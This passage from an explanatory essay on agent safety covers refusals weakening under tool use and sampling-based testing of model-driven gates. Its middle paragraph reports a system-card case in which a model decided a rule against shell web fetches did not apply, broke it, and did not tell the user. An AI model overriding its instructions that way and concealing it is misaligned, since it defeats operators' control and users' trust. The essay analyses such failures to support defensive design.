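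Context length also matters. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that tool use weakened refusals. It attributes this partly to the harmful request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the original request and image before the final answer restored some refusals. Repetition might also help with a long inbox, but it still depends on the model to follow the instruction.

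A model can also remember an instruction and still decide that it does not apply. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes a case in which the instructions told the model not to use shell commands to fetch web addresses. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the rule, argued that a literal reading would be absurd, and concluded that the rule did not apply. It then fetched the page and did not tell the user that it had broken the rule. Attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers appeared in less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, but nobody could have ruled out this one by reading the instructions. A network gate that blocked the shell's access to the web would have applied however the model interpreted them.

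An auditor's check of a payee rule remains valid until someone changes the rule, the payee list or the route to the bank. Model refusals and gates that rely on a language model have to be tested by sampling, and a new model, system prompt or tool can make the results out of date.

A gate is harder to test when its model refuses most attacks, because few dangerous calls reach it. Testers can instead send dangerous calls directly to the gate, as Sharma and colleagues did in *Ajar*. This gives them enough cases to estimate the gate's miss rate, but those calls may be easier to catch than the rare ones a resistant model would attempt.
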